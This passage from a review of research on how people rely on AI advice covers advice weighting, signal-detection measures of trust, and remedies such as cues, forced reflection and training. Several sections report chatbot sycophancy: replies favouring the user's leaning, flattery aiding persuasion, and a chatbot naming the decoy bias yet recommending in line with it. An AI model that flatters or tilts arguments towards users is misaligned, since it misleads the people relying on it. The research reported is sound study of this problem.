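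*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this because they don't know how good the adviser is. In two experiments in Milan, 89 people watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second and estimated its direction. They then saw an artificial adviser's estimate and confidence, and gave a final answer. The researchers compared these answers with those of a Bayesian model that made the best use of the same information.

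In the first experiment, participants had to learn from feedback how good each adviser was. The advisers were about as accurate as the participants on average, which would justify giving their advice a weight of 0.5, but participants gave it 0.36. This underweighting reduced accuracy most when the advice was best. An adviser who was about 20 points more accurate than the participants raised their accuracy by 16 points. Copying the adviser would have raised it by another 6 points, and the Bayesian model scored 12 points higher than the participants did with the advice.

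In the second experiment, Zonca's team told participants their own accuracy and each adviser's, but participants still gave the advice too little weight. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) compares this to accepting that an adviser generally knows more, but too often treating the current case as an exception. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gives another explanation, that people anchor on their own first estimate. If so, anchoring can cause under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

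These findings may not carry over to chatbots. In the advice experiments, people had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which was typically just a number, but a chatbot often answers first and gives reasons. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who got no feedback were far more willing to accept right answers after a chat than after a one-line statement. People also seem less inclined to favour their own opinion over a machine's. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* cites an experiment in which people correctly judged an algorithm's advice to be better than their own estimates.

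### Following too often or in the wrong cases

When people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they may have followed it too seldom, or they may have followed it about often enough but in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definitions do not separate these two problems, because they count every wrong answer a person accepts as over-reliance. They define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and the right level as that of an ideal decision-maker with the same information.

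Suppose the neighbour and a chatbot disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. On 50 of them, details of the question indicate that the chatbot has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and on the other 50 they indicate a 40 per cent chance. The neighbour does best by following the chatbot on the first 50 and rejecting its answer on the rest, which gives 40 + 30 = 70 right answers.

If the neighbour follows the chatbot on 30 questions chosen at random, 46 answers will be right. If the 30 questions are well chosen, 58 will be right. The neighbour therefore loses 12 right answers by following too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and another 12 by following in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. If the neighbour instead follows on 50 questions at random, reliance is at the ideal level, but only 50 answers will be right. The neighbour still loses 20 right answers,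 all through discrimination loss.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates the same two things without an ideal decision-maker. Let *H* be the share of wrong answers that a user rejects and *F* the share of right answers that the user rejects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed (2026)* gives the formulas

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

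where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. The first measure, *d*′, is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and 0 means no ability. The second, *c*, is the willingness to accept answers. It is positive for people who tend to accept and negative for people who tend to reject.

The table applies these formulas to percentages from three sets of experiments, including the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined.

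| Experiment | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, no pay or feedback | 20% | 12% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Shaw and Nave, pay and feedback | 42% | 8% | 1.22 | 0.81 |
| Berger and colleagues | 80% | 66% | 0.43 | −0.63 |
| Jones and colleagues, chat without feedback | 52% | 19% | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Jones and colleagues, one line without feedback | 68% | 75% | −0.21 | −0.57 |

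Shaw and Nave's participants who got no feedback accepted nearly everything, while people in Berger's data rejected most of the advice they disagreed with. Both groups were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the first seemed too trusting and the second too stubborn. With pay and feedback, people became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their willingness to accept answers changed little.

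The *c* values are not fully comparable. Berger's and Jones's figures cover only people who had first given a different answer, while Shaw and Nave's include people who would have given the chatbot's answer anyway. All the values also come from group averages, which can hide differences between people.

How readily users should accept a model's answers depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a right one, users should reject an answer only when the signs of error they notice are at least *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely in a wrong answer as in a right one, where *p* is the model's accuracy. This threshold is 1 for a model that is right half the time and 19 for one that is right 95 per cent of the time, so users of the more accurate model should accept most answers that seem only slightly odd. If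 accepting a wrong answer is 19 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the more accurate model's threshold falls to 1. Users may therefore be right to accept answers readily when asking about paint but not when asking about a drug dose.

### When trust is not reasonable

Even if people trust a chatbot the right amount on average, they won't know which answers to check if they can't distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones. Their confidence is little help. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants with access to the chatbot were about 82 per cent confident, with no significant difference between when it was right and when it was wrong. Yet they solved 74 per cent of the puzzles when it was right and 38 per cent when it was wrong. In the second experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, confidence rose when people had access to answers that were nearly all wrong.

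Some of this confidence is reasonable, because agreement from a usually accurate source should make people surer. But people also respond to things that don't indicate whether an answer is right. In the dot experiments, participants gave more weight to advisers who were more confident on average, even when those advisers were no more accurate. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, although they did not vary it experimentally. In the experiments by Schultze and colleagues, people moved towards advice they knew was useless.

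Collins's defence does not cover these cases. A stated accuracy of 85 per cent is a reason to follow an AI, but flattery is not, even if the AI is accurate.

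## What reduces these effects, and can a chatbot correct its user's biases?

A chatbot can correct a biased judgement, most clearly when it can give the right answer. In a large experiment, a random number shifted people's estimates far less after they had consulted a chatbot. The chatbot probably helped by supplying a good figure rather than by improving their reasoning. It also made another bias worse.

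Other remedies change how people use a model's answers. It is better for a remedy to improve discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, than to only lower trust, which makes people reject more of both. Few experiments measure how often people accept right answers as well as wrong ones, so it is often unclear which effect a remedy has.

### A chatbot that reduced anchoring

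The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment with 3,793 adults in the UK and US. The team asked them questions designed to bring out well-known biases and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group had no AI. The "Click" group could open a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Flash beside each question, and the "Shown" group had to send it at least one message before answering. The "Reflective" group also had to send a message, but its chatbot had instructions to ask questions rather than give answers.

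To test anchoring, the researchers asked some participants whether more or fewer than 100 babies are born in the US each day, and asked others the same question with 50,000. They told participants that the number was random, then asked for an estimate. The correct answer is about 9,900. Without AI, the median estimate was about 24,000 higher among people who saw the high anchor than among those who saw the low one. In the Shown group, it was 2,000 higher. Dividing these differences by the 49,900 gap between the anchors gives an anchoring index of 0.48 without AI and 0.04 in the Shown group.

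Three other questions tested different biases:

- **Sunk cost:** Participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when a library offered a better one free. They had already paid the hotel either a small deposit or the full price, and could not get it back.
- **Outcome bias**, judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time: Participants imagined being a taxi driver who had chosen the more reliable of two routes to the airport. The passenger either caught the flight or missed it, and participants chose a route for the next trip.
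- **Decoy effect**, in which a clearly inferior option makes a similar one look better: Participants chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print and online subscription for $125. Some also saw a print-only subscription for $125.

The table shows the size of each bias. The figures for the Click and Reflective groups follow from the regression results.

| Measure | No AI | Click | Shown | Reflective |
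|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring index | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Increase in people keeping the hotel room after paying in full | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Increase in people choosing the less reliable route after a missed flight | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Drop in people choosing the cheap subscription when the decoy was present | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points | 17 points |
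| Participants who finished | 94% | 83% | 70% | 65% |

The Shown group differed significantly from the group without AI on all four biases, but the decoy effect changed in the wrong direction. The researchers' own trials of the chatbot suggest why. When the decoy was absent, the chatbot could describe the $125 price as an anchor, which made the cheap subscription look like the safer choice. When the decoy was present, the chatbot could identify the bias correctly and still give advice that reflected it. It could point out that the decoy pushes people towards the print and online subscription, then recommend that subscription as the most logical choice.

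### Better answers or better reasoning?

The simplest explanation for the drop in anchoring is that the chatbot gave people the answer. In the regression results, the Shown group's median estimates were roughly 8,800 with the low anchor and 9,700 with the high one, both close to the true figure. These results imply a gap of about 800 rather than 2,000, though both gaps are small. The Reflective group talked to the same model without getting answers, and its anchoring did not fall significantly.

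It was sensible for people to adopt the chatbot's figure, which was a far more informative anchor than a random number. But they might have moved just as readily towards a wrong figure, and the experiment can't show whether they would have because no group received one. A model may also fail to correct an anchor on a question it knows less about, because irrelevant numbers can shift its own estimates.

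For the sunk cost question, which had no figure to look up, the chatbot argued that the library was better whatever the participants had already spent. If they had learned that principle, they should have been able to use it again. To test this, the researchers removed the chatbot and asked about a non-refundable ticket for a film with terrible reviews, along with a new decoy question about gym membership. The groups did not differ significantly on either question.

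Another possible explanation is that the groups ended up with different kinds of people. The chatbot took up to 10 seconds to reply, and many participants left. Those who finished were younger than those who left, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-median income. The researchers calculated that if the people who left had given the most extreme answers possible, some of the effects, including the one on anchoring, could shrink substantially or reverse.

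The worst case is unlikely for anchoring, though. The Reflective group took as long as the Shown group and lost slightly more people, yet its index was still 0.39, so losing participants doesn't seem to reduce anchoring by itself. The sunk cost result is less certain, because the Shown and Reflective groups were only 8 points apart. The choices were also all hypothetical.

### Recording a judgement first

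People who record an estimate before seeing the model's answer have to think of their own reasons, and can then compare the answer with their estimate. Judging first made the veterinary radiologists less likely to agree with the AI's findings, whether those were right or wrong, so it seems mainly to have lowered their trust in the AI.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined how AI advice affects people who have already committed to an answer. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The main question was whether the percentage was above or below 25. In 560 assessments with AI, the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 38.

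The experts therefore rarely changed sides, and when they did, the change was more often wrong than right. Recording a judgement had not made them good at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. The reported rate of automation bias, 7 per cent (38 out of 560), is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. The rate must have been higher among cases where the AI contradicted a correct expert.

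The main cost of recording a judgement first, ignoring good advice, is highest for beginners.

### Forced reflection

Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to do this, which they called cognitive forcing, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), before chatbots were in wide use. Some people had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard.

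A fall in over-reliance doesn't prove that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who has to wait may use the time to check the answer, or may just become less willing to accept it.

The Reflective chatbot took the idea further by asking questions and withholding its answer altogether. This did little to reduce the four biases in the table, but it made moral judgements more consistent. Participants considered two ways of killing one person to save five: switching a train to another track or pushing a man off a bridge. Without AI, the share who approved was 71 percentage points higher for switching the track than for pushing the man, and with the Reflective chatbot the gap was 56 points. But some philosophers think the two acts differ morally, so more consistent judgements aren't necessarily more accurate.

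Reflection also takes effort. Participants in the Reflective group typically spent nearly 10 minutes on the survey, compared with 6 minutes without AI. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested six milder obstacles, each on the same 24 people. Some obstacles required users to contribute something first, some limited access to the generated text, and some changed the output. All six increased workload and completion time, but also made people feel that the work was more their own. The effects on memory were less consistent. The same obstacle could help one person and hinder another, depending on their goals.

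### Considering the opposite

If an anchor brings to mind facts that support it, looking for reasons against it should weaken its effect. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tested this in 2000 by asking car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or low price. The price influenced the experts less if they first had to think of reasons it might be wrong.

A chatbot can supply such reasons, but may not unless the user asks. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a chatbot's first reply was 23.4 percentage points more likely to raise points in favour of an option if the user's message leaned that way. In its replies to standard opening messages for 30 decisions, it gave more arguments for the user's side in 24 and more arguments against it in only 2. Asking for the case against may bring out some of the arguments such a reply omits.

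A chatbot can usually argue against anything. If its objections to a right answer sound as good as its objections to a wrong one, hearing them only lowers the user's trust in both. To tell the right answer from the wrong one, the user has to check the objections, for instance by asking whether the walls really are bare plaster. The car experts knew the subject and thought of their own reasons, so their results may not apply to a beginner who reads a chatbot's list.

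Users can also argue against the chatbot themselves, but they seem reluctant to do so. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either an AI or a person. People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and were more persuaded. They apparently saw little point in arguing because they thought an AI's mind couldn't be changed. When the researchers told participants that an AI's mind could be changed, or gave them the goal of persuading it, they argued more and the AI lost some of its persuasive advantage.

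Arguing back therefore defends against persuasion, but it protects mistaken opinions as well as correct ones. According to Tomaino, it works because people come up with more reasons for what they already believe.

### Accuracy cues

To help people decide which answers to check, a cue about accuracy has to differ between right and wrong answers. A general notice, such as "this model is right 80 per cent of the time", can only help them set their overall level of trust.

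*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* combined the two kinds of cue. Much of the team had also worked on the earlier trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. In the new trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Half the physicians, the control group, saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a medical benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three LLMs of different families.

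Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all the improvement came from the three cases with errors, scores in those cases rose by about 15 points. Errors in the earlier trial lowered scores by 14.0 points over all six cases. If errors did as much harm in this trial, the cues recovered a little more than half of the loss, but this estimate is rough because the two trials used different models and the confidence interval is wide.

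The result is promising, but the score combines cases with and without errors, so it does not show that physicians became better at telling good advice from bad. They might have rejected more bad advice, made better use of good advice, or both. The trial also does not show how much of the effect came from the general notice and how much from the coloured lights.

The lights may work less well outside the trial. The trial used planted errors, which may not resemble the mistakes LLMs make themselves and may be easier for other models to spot. If all the models share a misconception, a wrong answer could get a green light and become more convincing, much as unhedged mistakes did when a system hedged some of its other answers.

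Citations can have this effect too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with an LLM's help. The study also compared their responses to advice with and without a supporting citation.

| Physicians' response | Without a supporting citation | With a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice when they had been wrong | 34% | 77% |
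| Resisted wrong advice when they had been right | 92% | 35% |
| Discrimination (*d*′) | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Willingness to accept (*c*) | −0.91 | 0.56 |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two using signal detection theory formulas. Physicians were much more willing to accept advice when it had a supporting citation, but they were worse at telling good advice from bad (discrimination). Citations were not randomly assigned, so differences between the questions may explain part of this. Physicians still gained overall, because helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one.

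Explanations are no safer for users to rely on. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

A separate tool for checking facts may be more useful because it brings in other evidence. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which such a tool made people more sceptical of a chatbot's misinformation. This scepticism helps people tell true information from false only if they don't come to doubt true information just as much. Using the tool also takes an extra step, which people may skip when an answer already sounds right.

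### Chatbots that question or disagree

A chatbot could also challenge its user without being asked. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("it is people who choose the AI that agrees") that Braden Hall and William Hart tested this with 438 people, who each discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One chatbot validated the person's views, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour.

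People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. Hall and Hart measured engagement, not whether anyone made a better decision, so their experiment doesn't show an improvement in discrimination. It also covered only one conversation on one kind of problem.

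Chatbots that disagree with their users can change their opinions. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people trusted an opposing chatbot less than the alternatives and thought it communicated less well, but their opinions shifted more. In *Depolarization Through Conversations with AI*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two experiments in which chatbots argued against the most polarised political views of 1,035 people, and those views became less polarised. Chatbots that listened actively and were receptive to the other side also increased intellectual humility and reduced hostility towards people with opposing views.

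A less extreme opinion isn't always more accurate, and many political questions have no agreed answer to check it against. Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle had a correct answer, and random examples helped people more than examples chosen to contradict them. A chatbot that always disagrees may therefore be less useful than one that presents a fair sample of the evidence.

People can also reject a challenge that would have helped them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices thought a less sycophantic chatbot offered more alternative ideas and improved their work more. But one participant rated the chatbot as unreliable because it reported a problem they didn't believe was there. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), Cox, Wester and van Berkel found that direct feedback from a chatbot increased reactance (the urge to resist being told what to do) and made people less inclined to act on the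 feedback.

The greatest obstacle may be that companies could lose users to more agreeable competitors if they make their chatbots less sycophantic by default. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that participants consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones that challenged their political beliefs. Developers can reduce sycophancy fairly easily in some settings. Lee's article also describes simulations with eight models in which an instruction not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut replies that affirmed delusions by 73.8 per cent.

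### Training

Training could teach people where models fail and give them practice at finding mistakes. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes an exercise of this kind for second-year medical students, who attended a lecture on AI's abilities and limits and then worked with a chatbot.

There is little evidence that such training helps people tell good AI advice from bad. All participants in the trial of accuracy cues and the earlier trial of 44 physicians received training, so neither trial can be used to measure the training's effect. Among the consultants, a short introduction to GPT-4 seemed to do more harm than good.

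Training about biases in general has worked better. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported that a single session with a computer game or a video reduced several biases, including anchoring, and that some of the benefit remained two to three months later. The game, which gave players feedback and practice as well as explanations, worked better than the video. The chatbot in the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment gave users advice but no practice, which may be why it had no lasting effect.

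Feedback combined with pay also helped people tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but someone who asks a chatbot about a career or a diagnosis may wait months to learn whether the answer was right, or may never find out.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, so that their overseers can remain aware of automation bias. The Act describes this bias as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override the output. The article does not cover ordinary chatbot conversations, such as one about painting a flat.

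The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to delay this to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Warnings about biased writing assistants have failed, which suggests that awareness alone will do little. The effect of these duties will therefore depend largely on whether providers also give overseers the time and information to check individual outputs.

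### A routine for one estimate

A short routine can combine several of these remedies. Suppose the neighbour wants to know how many hours to set aside for painting the flat.

| Step | Example | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Write a range | The neighbour writes "20 to 60 hours, probably 40". | They have tested recording a judgement first, though not the added value of a range. |
| Ask without revealing it | In a new conversation, the neighbour describes the rooms and walls and asks how long the job will take. The chatbot answers 60. | They have shown that a revealed view sways models, but not that hiding it makes users' final estimates more accurate. |
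| Ask for the case against | The neighbour asks why 60 might be too high or too low. The reply mentions that 10 of the hours are for ceilings, which the neighbour isn't painting, so the figure becomes 50. | They have tested it with people who think of their own reasons. It is less certain that a chatbot's reasons work as well. |
| Combine | The neighbour settles on a figure between 40 and 50. | The benefit of averaging is well established for independent errors, but not as the last step of this routine. |

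For the last step, if the neighbour's guesses are typically off by twice as much as the chatbot's, the best weight for the chatbot's estimate is again 0.8, which gives 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 48 hours. If the neighbour doesn't know which of them is more accurate, the midpoint of 45 hours is reasonable. The two results differ by only 3 hours, so finding out about the ceilings mattered more than choosing the exact weight.

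The third step needs the most care. The neighbour lowered the figure because of a fact they could check. If the chatbot had dropped from 60 to 50 only because the neighbour sounded doubtful, the change would not have been evidence about the flat. The routine might take ten minutes, which is worthwhile before booking a week off work but too long for deciding how many brushes to buy.
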